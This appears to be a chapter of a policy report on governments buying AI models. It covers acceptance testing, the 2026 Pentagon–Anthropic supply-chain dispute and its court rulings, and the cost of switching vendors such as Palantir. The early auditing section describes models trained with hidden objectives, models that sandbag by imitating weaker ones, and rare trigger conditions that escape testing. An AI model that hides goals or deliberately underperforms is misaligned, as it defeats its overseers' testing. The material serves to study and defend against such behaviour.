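More testing doesn't help if the fault depends on a condition that never occurs in the test. This may happen by accident. An office that tests in winter with last year's documents won't see how the model treats a form that the tax authority introduces in April. Someone could also choose the condition deliberately. If a model behaved differently only when a claim carried one particular eight-digit reference number, a tester using random numbers would trigger the behaviour on average once in 100 million tries, and would need about 300 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing it.

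### Looking for objectives that a model hides

Researchers have tested whether auditors can detect deliberate concealment. They train a model to have a secret aim or behaviour, then use people or software with no prior information about it to look for it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) tested at Anthropic whether investigators could find an objective that had been trained into a model. They trained the model to do whatever it predicted would score well with the programs that grade answers during training, even where those programs reward the wrong thing. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not.

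One model and four teams are too few to establish a general detection rate, but the difference in access matters for governments. An agency that reaches a model through a cloud service has the same access as the fourth team. Even having the weights doesn't guarantee success. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) tested an AI system that investigated the same model with tools for examining its internal workings. The system found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another program combined the findings of many attempts.

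*AuditBench* (2026) suggests that auditors who can only send prompts may still be able to find hidden behaviours in a model. It tested an automated investigator on 56 models built for the study, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, that the models don't disclose when asked. The investigator did best with tools that need no access to the weights and use other models to generate many varied prompts. But its success depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted, and behaviours were harder to find in models trained to resist disclosure.

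A model might also do badly on purpose, or hold back an ability until some condition applies. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones. Questioning the models failed because the deceptive ones convincingly imitated a weaker model. Further training on correct examples brought out their full ability, but only testers who can retrain the model can use that method.

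In all these experiments, the researchers had planted something to find. A real agency doesn't know whether anything is hidden in its model, so finding nothing is only weak reassurance. No developer is publicly known to have supplied a government with a model that secretly served the developer. Doing so would be the most serious use of control over training, and ordinary acceptance tests would probably miss a careful attempt.

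Agencies can reduce this risk by limiting what they delegate to one model. The benefits office could also run 50 of its daily claims through a second developer's model and have a caseworker review each disagreement. Two developers are unlikely to have planted the same hidden condition, although their models may share ordinary mistakes because they learned from similar text. Random checks of live decisions also continue after the acceptance test, so they can catch a condition that arises only later.

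### Accepting or refusing a new version

An agency can combine these methods into a routine that it repeats for every replacement.

1. **Freeze the whole configuration.** The agency records the exact model version, the instructions and the filter settings, and turns off automatic upgrades where the host allows it. It logs the version used for each decision, so that staff can find the affected claims if a fault emerges.
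2. **Check that it stays frozen.** Every night the software sends the same 200 invented claims to the model and compares the answers with earlier ones. A model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, so the agency first measures how much the answers normally vary. A jump above that level suggests that somebody has changed something.
3. **Run a regression test.** This is a test of whether a new version still does what the old one did. Both versions process the same stored claims, and caseworkers examine only the differences. If the versions disagree on 1.5% of 30,000 claims, staff have 450 to check, which takes one person about two weeks. The method can't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the office still needs cases with independently checked answers. It should also change some of its test claims regularly, because a company that hosts the model may be able to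 see them.
4. **Release the version in stages.** The new model first works in the background on real claims, while the old one still supplies the answers. At 1,000 claims a day, six weeks of this gives the office its 30,000 cases. The new version then takes over a small share of live claims under close supervision, and later the rest.
5. **Keep the power to refuse and to go back.** A named official decides whether to accept the version, using limits set before the test. These should include limits for particular groups, such as cleaners with three employers. The old version stays available until the new one has handled live claims for some time.

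The Pentagon already does some of this testing for Claude Gov. Civilian agencies that use a developer's own service often have much less time to test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available to agencies a day after their public release, and an agency that switched to them immediately could not have run a six-week comparison first.

The testing routine takes the benefits office about ten weeks: six running the new version in the background, two examining the differences and two using it on a small share of live claims. If the host gives 60 days' notice before it retires the old version, the office will have to switch before it has finished testing. The office can refuse the new version only if it has another model ready or enough caseworkers to process the claims by hand.

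## Reading the terms of use: the Pentagon and Anthropic

A developer's usage policy can forbid an agency from using a model for its intended task, even if the model passes all the agency's tests. The contract normally makes the policy binding on the customer. In 2026, a disagreement over two such restrictions led the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic from its supply chain. Two courts then disagreed about whether the Pentagon had acted lawfully.

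### How a usage policy binds a government

An agency that buys directly from a developer accepts the policy in its own contract. If it buys through a prime contractor, as the Pentagon did with Claude, the contractor accepts the policy and must ensure that the agency follows it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026 the Pentagon's version had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding.

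The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it. Such a limit can still be a control point. Suppose the AI developer in the invented benefits office forbids customers to stop anyone's benefits without human review, and the ministry wants to skip that review for small claims. The developer never sees a claim, but the ministry's lawyers will advise against a breach because it could entitle the developer to end the contract. The consultancy may refuse to build the feature, because a breach would endanger its access to the model for other clients. The developer could also learn of the use from a journalist, as Microsoft did with the Israeli unit, and decline to supply the next version.

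All of this depends on someone at the customer taking the contract seriously. An agency that ignored the policy on a classified network might go undetected for years.

The wording of a policy also leaves room for dispute. If one caseworker approves 300 terminations an hour, someone has to decide whether that counts as human review. If the contract doesn't say who decides, the agency may not learn how the vendor interprets the rule until the vendor objects.

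### From a new contract term to an ultimatum

The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's restrictions for about two years. During that time, its security agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

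On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand a general rule. His AI strategy memorandum ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". From then on, a Pentagon negotiator who accepted Anthropic's two bans would have gone against a written order.

The emails between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael stayed polite, and both sides traded draft wording. Amodei defended the ban on autonomous warfare because he thought Claude could not yet carry it out reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. In defending the ban on surveillance, he wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law did not anticipate. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it preferred another supplier.

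Both sides also argued in public, Amodei in a long essay and a newspaper interview, and Hegseth in remarks about models that "won't allow you to fight wars". The two men met on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but added that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies, or the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

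The two threats are hard to reconcile, as the California court later pointed out, because the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. They do make sense together as a bargaining tactic, since Anthropic stood to lose its government business if it refused and might have to supply the unrestricted model anyway.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access the Pentagon wanted.

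### The actions of 27 February and the March designations

At 3:47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company. He also declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to write its advertisements. The government later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban.

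Michael's memorandum setting out the risk is dated Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Hegseth signed two determinations on 3 March, one for each law the Pentagon relied on, and Anthropic received notice of them the next day. Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief that the two laws are separate authorities. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, is a defence procurement provision dating from 2010. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and is also available to other agencies.

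On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, he had described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security. The email suggests that the Pentagon still saw a signed contract as the way to resolve the dispute. That is easier to explain if the designation was partly a bargaining tool than if officials feared sabotage.

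The government also had considerable leverage over Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the designation. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons. Anthropic estimated that, if the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026. The government did not rebut these estimates. Anthropic still kept both bans.

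### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI says the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, and that existing law, along with safeguards that OpenAI runs, protects against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

In a memo to his staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". The news site The Information published the memo, and the government later submitted it to the California court. The remark is the opinion of a rival who had just lost the business, and the court did not rule on it.

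Anthropic wanted to forbid two uses even where the law permits them, whereas a limit that refers to existing law forbids only what is already illegal and loosens if the law does. But safeguards that the vendor operates may be able to block a request, which Anthropic could not do on the Pentagon's systems. A company that signs an "any lawful use" clause can therefore have more practical control over the customer than one that refuses.

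### Why there were two court cases

Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that the 2018 law sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington and gives a company 60 days from its notice to file one. Anthropic filed there on 9 March. The same day, it sued in California over the other designation, the two social media orders and the actions of the agencies that had followed them.

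The early rulings went in opposite directions. On 26 March the California court suspended the measures challenged there but left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the supply of AI during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

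The final rulings turn partly on the wording of the two statutes.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| The effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product or its information |
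| What the law protects | National security systems | Covered information technology products |
| Court and date | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026, by 2–1 |
| Does Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Freedom of speech | The government retaliated unlawfully | The Pentagon acted on a refused contract term, not on the company's views |
| Fair procedure | The company should have had notice first | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
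| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California read § 3252 as a law about covert acts, such as a supplier hiding malicious code in a component. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and argued for them over months. She wrote that a technology vendor "does not become a potential adversary of the United States" by asking probing questions or insisting on a contract term.

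She also found that the Pentagon had skipped the statute's safeguards. The Secretary must consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not be enough. Hegseth's letters to the congressional committees were identical and discussed no such measures. The Pentagon's own rules require a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. One obvious less intrusive measure was to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help.

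On free speech, the judge relied mostly on the government's own words. Michael's memorandum says that Anthropic's risk level rose when it began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. The judge didn't accept this, because nobody had raised a supply chain concern during two years of work under the same restrictions, and the first mention came after the dispute became public.

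Anthropic did not win on every claim. The judge rejected its argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and dismissed claims against agencies that had played no part. For several other agencies, including Health and Human Services and Veterans Affairs, she found too little evidence of a final decision to support one of the statutory claims.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling and the dissent

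Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Rao, started from a broader statute, the 2018 law, which covers "any person", so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. Anthropic argued that because the definition also uses the words "sabotage" and "maliciously", to "otherwise manipulate" a product must require a bad motive too. The majority disagreed. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic's rehearing petition quotes the majority as saying the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

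Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and Claude had refused some government requests. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. The D.C. Circuit concluded that this left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". It held that the exclusion resulted from Anthropic's "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not from its support for AI regulation. The statute lets an agency delay notice for urgent national security reasons, and the majority found Anthropic's later opportunity to respond sufficient.

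The majority's reading has some basis in the text, because Congress wrote "any person" and "manipulate" in 2018 where the older law uses "an adversary" and "subvert". But that reading makes the word "maliciously" nearly redundant. If designing a product to refuse certain tasks already counts as manipulation, Congress had little need to mention malicious functions separately.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk quotes her as writing that a contractor in Anthropic's position must now "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She disagreed that Congress had this scenario in mind. In her view, Congress passed the law to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

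Different wording can explain why the two courts disagreed about the definition, but not why they disagreed about free speech, since both were looking at the same events. The majority's view that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused the term fits the deadline of 27 February, which concerned only that term. It is harder to reconcile with the government's statement to the California court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever rights the Pentagon had under the contract. Judge Lin took this as a concession that accepting the term would not have saved the company. If she was right, the refusal cannot be the whole explanation. Michael's email of 4 March is evidence against her reading, as he evidently thought a deal was still worth making. On balance the record suggests that the refusal started the conflict and that the publicity made the punishment much harsher, which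 is consistent with parts of both opinions.

### Where the cases stand

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same panel or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. However, three cases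 are weak evidence for a forecast, and courts refuse most such requests.

In California, Anthropic has a permanent injunction. The government had appealed the earlier temporary injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

Anthropic's loss matters more to contractors than its win because, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observed, the government only had to win once. The March designation under the 2018 law remains in force, so companies working for the Pentagon should treat it as a current obligation and check their products for indirect uses of Claude, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*.

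### The argument against a vendor's veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. There is a serious argument behind the accusation. Voters can remove a government that uses AI badly, and courts can stop one that breaks the law, but nobody elects a company's executives, and a citizen who dislikes their usage policy cannot appeal against it. If a legislature has approved fraud checks on benefit claims, a supplier in another country should not be able to cancel them by changing the policy on its website. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, bases the military version of this argument on the need to plan. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier that stays in a critical system while it "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer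 also filed a brief supporting the government.

Proof that Anthropic wanted to approve individual operations would best support this argument. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Explaining this later, he said that Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" if it wanted an exception to one of the two bans. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage policy.

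If Michael's account is accurate, Anthropic was offering flexibility, but of a kind that strengthens the Pentagon's case. A commander can plan around a flat ban on autonomous weapons because the limit is known in advance. If the company grants exceptions by telephone, an executive would have to decide during an attack whether a particular use may go ahead, which would be a veto in the ordinary sense. However, the account comes from one party to the negotiation, and the Pentagon could have turned down the exception and kept the flat ban.

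The disputed operation is weaker evidence. An Anthropic executive, whom Michael did not name, had apparently questioned Claude's use in the operation when talking to a company that supplies software for military operations. The record doesn't show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability or the morality of the operation. Michael did not identify any attempt to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. A planner who heard about the conversation could reasonably have wanted a firm assurance, and Amodei gave one.

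Anthropic also offered to disclaim any veto. In his public statement of 26 February, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said that Anthropic had never tried to restrict its technology "in an ad hoc manner". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him as saying that the exceptions Anthropic wanted concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". The disclaimer addresses the fear that the Pentagon would have to telephone Anthropic for approval, and it would help the Pentagon in a borderline case. It cannot satisfy someone who thinks that a supplier should impose no limits on lawful uses, because it leaves the two bans in place.

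### The argument for a supplier's right to refuse

A company that makes a product usually knows better than the buyer where it fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic based the bans on its understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". An aircraft manufacturer that refuses to certify a plane for a certain load does not claim authority over air force strategy. The Pentagon can test the model itself and may decide that an imperfect weapon is better than none, but a supplier that expects its product to kill the wrong people has an ordinary reason not to sell it for that use.

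The ban on surveillance needs a different justification, because Amodei worried partly that Claude would be too good at it. Surveillance laws were written when watching people took a lot of labour. Suppose the law lets an official read anyone's public posts. One official can follow perhaps fifty people closely, so legislators never had to decide whether an official may follow everyone. A language model could read every public post in the country and summarise each person's opinions, and each step might still be lawful. "Any lawful use" would then permit something that no legislature had considered.

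This argument explains why lawfulness may be too low a standard for a few years, but not why a company should set the higher one. Anthropic's answer to that is weaker than its answer on reliability, and its disclaimer makes the problem clearer. If elected governments make the decisions, a company that overrides them because the law is out of date is making an exception for its own judgement. The proper remedy is new legislation, which Amodei has also called for. A private ban can only partly cover the gap until then, since Hegseth could turn to the vendors who had never raised such concerns.

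It matters a good deal whether a supplier refuses at the start or after the customer has come to depend on it. Anthropic had stated both bans from the beginning, and it offered to ease the Pentagon's departure. A company trying to exploit its position would have made leaving harder. But the Pentagon had let itself rely on one developer's models in classified work, so even an open and longstanding restriction had become hard to avoid. With a second approved model ready in 2025, the department would probably have settled the same disagreement by changing suppliers.

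Neither principle justifies everything its supporters used it to defend. The government's right to choose its suppliers lets it stop buying Claude, as Judge Lin said explicitly, but that right doesn't obviously extend to trying to stop a boot maker from buying Claude.

### The same clause in civilian contracts

Hegseth's order of January 2026 applies only to Pentagon contracts. In March the General Services Administration proposed a clause for AI bought by civilian agencies that would require suppliers to allow any lawful government use. The clause binds a supplier only once it is in a contract, so an official should check whether it appears in the signed agreement or its amendments, and whether it overrides the vendor's usage policy. If a reseller holds the contract, the official also needs to know whether the developer has agreed to the clause, because a reseller can't grant rights it doesn't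 have.

A civilian agency needs the clause more for ordinary decisions about people than for weapons or intelligence work. A usage policy written for businesses may restrict automated decisions on housing, credit or benefits, and an executed function in a benefits office involves such decisions. The clause would remove that contractual limit, but it would not prevent refusals that come from the model's training. It would also remove a safeguard that claimants might have wanted, particularly where there is little law on automated decisions.

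The D.C. Circuit's ruling may matter outside defence. The 2018 law gives its powers to an "agency head", and the majority's reading of "manipulate" does not depend on a military context. A civilian department would still have to find that an exclusion was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure would do. That would be hard to argue about a model that reads payslips, but easier for a department that handles border control, energy or tax records. Suppliers to such a department would know this when they negotiated.

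## Working out what it would cost to leave

An agency that objects to a vendor's price, terms or latest model can threaten to buy from someone else. The strength of that threat depends on the switching cost, the one-off cost of moving to another supplier, including disruption to the service. An agency is locked in when leaving would cost it more than staying on worse terms.

### The most a vendor can charge

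Four numbers give a rough limit on what a vendor can charge. In an invented case, a replacement for an agency's data platform would cost £45 million a year. Moving the data and rebuilding the applications would cost £60 million, and errors and delays during the move another £20 million. The agency expects to need the platform for four more years. If $R$ is the yearly cost of the replacement, $M$ the cost of migration, $D$ the cost of disruption and $T$ the number of years, the present vendor can charge up to

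$$P = R + \frac{M + D}{T} = 45 + \frac{60 + 20}{4} = 65$$

million pounds a year before leaving pays. At that price, the agency spends £260 million over four years whether it stays or goes. The vendor can therefore ask for £20 million a year more than its rival without offering anything better.

If the agency halves the migration cost to £30 million, the limit falls to £57.5 million. The agency can gain from this even if it never leaves. A vendor charging the full £65 million would have to cut its price by £7.5 million a year to keep the contract. Over four years, that would save the agency £30 million, the same amount it took off the migration cost.

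The length of time matters too, because a longer period spreads the cost of moving over more years.

| Years the agency looks ahead | Limit if migration costs £60m | Limit if migration costs £30m |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | £85m a year | £70m a year |
| 4 | £65m a year | £57.5m a year |
| 8 | £55m a year | £51.25m a year |

An agency that renews for two years at a time can therefore keep staying when it would do better to leave. Suppose the vendor charges £70 million a year. Over two years, staying costs £140 million and leaving costs £170 million, so the agency renews. The comparison is the same every two years, so it keeps renewing. After eight years it has paid £560 million, while leaving at the start would have cost £440 million.

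### What the sum leaves out

The agency pays for a migration at the start and saves money only later, so discounting (valuing later money less than money today) makes leaving look worse. At a rate of 3.5% a year, with yearly payments made at year end, the limit rises from £65 million to about £66.8 million.

Risk usually has a larger effect. If there is a one-in-four chance that migration will cost twice as much as planned, its expected cost is £75 million and the limit is £68.75 million. An official may demand an even bigger saving before agreeing to move, because a failed migration could end her career and an expensive renewal probably wouldn't.

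Lost staff knowledge is harder to price. People who have spent years learning one product's tools will be slower with another. The problem is worse when nobody at an agency remembers why its workflows are set up as they are, because the agency can't tell a new supplier what to build. This loss of knowledge raises the cost of migration every year but doesn't appear in any budget.

The vendor may also use its advantage in ways that don't raise the price, such as making repairs more slowly or securing a longer renewal. An auditor who checks only the price would miss these.

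The formula applies only if the agency must have the service. If the platform is worth only £50 million a year to the agency, the vendor can't charge £65 million, because the agency would be better off without it. Vendors also have a reason to offer low prices at first, since they can charge more once the customer is captive. When several vendors compete this way, the early discounts may make up for much of the later premium, but an agency that accepts a free pilot from a single company can't count on that.

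### The decision to keep Palantir until 2029

The first term of Palantir's contract for the FDP ends in March 2027, so ministers had to decide in 2026 whether to extend it. Two committees of MPs urged them not to.

One of the committees called Palantir's role an "unacceptable point of weakness" and warned against relying on a small number of American technology firms, according to The Star's *UK reviewing Palantir's NHS contract amid pressure to use break clause* (2026). The Health and Social Care Committee was more concerned about patients. In a letter to the health innovation minister, Preet Kaur Gill, it warned that the public had a "serious mistrust" of Palantir and that people might refuse to let the NHS use their information. It also pointed out that the government had admitted some trusts already had better tools. According to The Register's article on the letter, reposted by SoylentNews,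 the committee wanted preparations to begin at once so that a replacement could be ready by March 2027.

The formula leaves out the committee's point about trust, which counts against staying with the supplier. If many patients withhold their data because they dislike the supplier, a cheaper contract would not make up for the health service's loss.

Palantir argued that leaving would "harm patient care". In Digital Health's *Government considers use of break clause in Palantir NHS contract* (2026), Palantir's British executive vice-chair, Louis Mosley, cited NHS England's contested figures for operations and discharges. He also said the programme would bring £150 million in benefits by the end of the decade, a return of £5 for every pound spent. Both figures can be right only if spending totals £30 million, less than a tenth of the contract's headline value. A better argument for Palantir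 is that nobody has run an alternative on this scale. The Week reported that the company's defenders have called a switch "a significant gamble".

Ministers who reviewed the deal concluded that removing Palantir would be "too disruptive", according to a Financial Times report cited by The Week. On 16 November 2026 James Frith, the health innovation minister, told Parliament that Palantir would stay until March 2029. The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029* adds that the government will begin buying a replacement in the second half of 2027 and expects the purchase to take about 18 months. Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid. He called the extension "a bridge, not the final destination", according to UA.News' *Britain extends Palantir’s NHS contract until 2029*, which relays a Politico report. *Palantir and the NHS*, by the campaign group EveryDoctor,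 says the government's reason for the extension was continuity of care.

The government will have very little time to move to a new supplier. If the procurement starts on 1 July 2027 and lasts 18 months, the government will choose a supplier around New Year 2029, three months before Palantir's contract runs out. If it starts in December 2027, the contract will end before the government has chosen. In 2023, NHS England allowed twelve months just to move its pandemic products to whichever platform won, and far more now runs on Foundry. The government will probably need Palantir after March 2029, unless it shortens the procurement or lets the new supplier take over in stages. The existing contract has two more optional years, so ministers could extend it again.

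According to the pseudonymous blogger europeanpowell in *One end date is not an exit*, Foxglove says ministers could have left in 2027 because the contract already obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after it ends. If that is right, the support could have lasted until March 2029, when the extension ends, so hospitals could have kept their tools for just as long under either plan.

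A supplier that owed only exit support would still have had less opportunity to add hospitals and applications, and everyone would have been working towards a fixed end. But the government would have given up its two optional years, which it may need if the procurement is late. The comparison would also depend on what Palantir could charge for the support and whether the support covered new work or only the handover.

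### Was the government locked in?

By November 2026, extending the contract was the prudent choice. Palantir's first term had just over four months left, no replacement was under contract, and NHS England's national services ran on the platform. Even a minister who wanted to remove Palantir would have struggled to justify interrupting those services.

But the government had allowed itself to reach that point. In a June session recorded in the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the Labour MP Ben Coleman repeatedly asked whether a new supplier could be in place by March 2027. Ayub Bhayat, the NHS England director responsible for the FDP, replied that he had no answer and was waiting for commercial advice, but said the original purchase had taken more than 15 months. At that pace, a new purchase would have had to begin by about December 2025 to produce a winner by March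 2027, and earlier to leave time for migration.

Bhayat also told the committee that NHS England had to notify Palantir by December if it was *not* extending the contract. In fact, the contract requires notice if NHS England does want to extend it. He may have misspoken under pressure, but an organisation that treats renewal as the default is less likely to prepare to leave.

The committee wanted a replacement within about nine months of its letter, which was optimistic because the previous purchase alone had taken much longer. Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, thought March 2027 was still possible, but only if NHS England first decided what it wanted. Setting common standards and letting local bodies choose their tools would take much less time than buying another single product for everyone. Sir Nigel Shadbolt of the Open Data Institute said an all-British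 replacement by that date would be "a stretch".

People who run NHS systems say moving off Palantir would be disruptive but possible. Will Monaghan, who runs digital services for hospitals in Leicester and Northamptonshire, told a conference in March that the NHS could "lift and shift" to another platform, but that this would be "incredibly disruptive". His counterpart in north-west London, Kavitha Saravanakumar, said her organisation would cope and could take some of its work with it. That month, a senior government figure told the Financial Times that the government was confident it could remove Palantir if it wanted to, according to Digital Health.

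The cost would also vary widely between organisations. Hennessy agreed with the committee's chair that the organisations most at risk of lock-in are those that had very little before the FDP and have built everything on it. A trust that uses none of the applications could leave immediately. A single judgement that removal is "too disruptive" ignores this difference. A staged exit that began with the well-equipped trusts would have been a reasonable compromise.

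This is best described as temporary lock-in caused by late preparation. There is no public sign that Palantir used its position to raise the price or worsen the terms. But according to europeanpowell, Foxglove says Palantir's chief lobbyist told MPs the extension was certain. If so, the company had little reason to offer anything in return, even though Gill had told the committee in June that Palantir should "absolutely not" assume a renewal.

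Leaving could become harder over the next two years. As the MP Martin Wrigley told the hearing, NHS England's planning framework asks acute, community and mental health providers to join the FDP and use its core products by 2028–29. That financial year ends in March 2029, so the last trusts could be moving onto Foundry in the month Palantir's contract expires. Unless the government changes that target or chooses a successor that can take over the applications unaltered, the money it spends on moving trusts onto Foundry will also raise the cost of leaving.

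### Removing Claude from the US government

The US government had much less time to think about its exit from Anthropic. According to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, President Trump's order of 27 February 2026 gave the Pentagon six months to remove Claude because it was already built into military platforms, but most other agencies had to stop using Anthropic's technology at once.

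Civilian agencies could cut access quickly, and the General Services Administration did so the same day. Most civilian staff were probably using Claude as an assistant, so an official who lost access could use another chatbot or write a memo unaided. This is an inference, because no agency is known to have published a count of the work it lost.

The Pentagon had no ready substitute for Claude on its classified systems. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported in February that Claude was the only model on those systems, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were available only on unclassified ones. A senior official conceded that rival models were "just behind" for specialised government work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026).

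Pentagon officials disagreed in public about how hard it would be to replace Anthropic's products. Under Secretary Emil Michael expected the department's earlier work with other developers to make the change easier, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CTO predicts minimal disruption in Anthropic exit*. But in March the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start replacing the Anthropic products used for operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

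Maven used many prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Models respond differently to the same instructions, so installing another model also meant testing each prompt on it and rewriting those that no longer worked. Security staff then had to certify the changed system for classified use. Meanwhile, some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel, and others delayed in the hope that the dispute would end.

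Joe Saunders, the head of a government contractor, told Military Times that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon finished in a little over seven months. An agency should therefore be wary of estimates of what leaving would take when they come from people who work with the existing product, though the Pentagon had advantages few agencies share. The order came from the top of the department, and by 1 May seven companies had agreed to put their technology on classified networks, according to TAG24's *Pentagon snubs Anthropic as it secures classified AI deals with tech giants*.

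ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* reported that Anthropic had also offered to help with the handover. Broadcom, by contrast, had refused such help to the Dutch tunnels agency. An agency can't count on its supplier's help, so its estimate of disruption should allow for a supplier that does only what a court or contract requires.

The deadline moved twice from the original six months, which would have ended on 27 August. A memo of 6 March gave 180 days, to 2 September, and a nearly identical memo of 2 April restarted the count, moving the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reported one important change in the later memo, which no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

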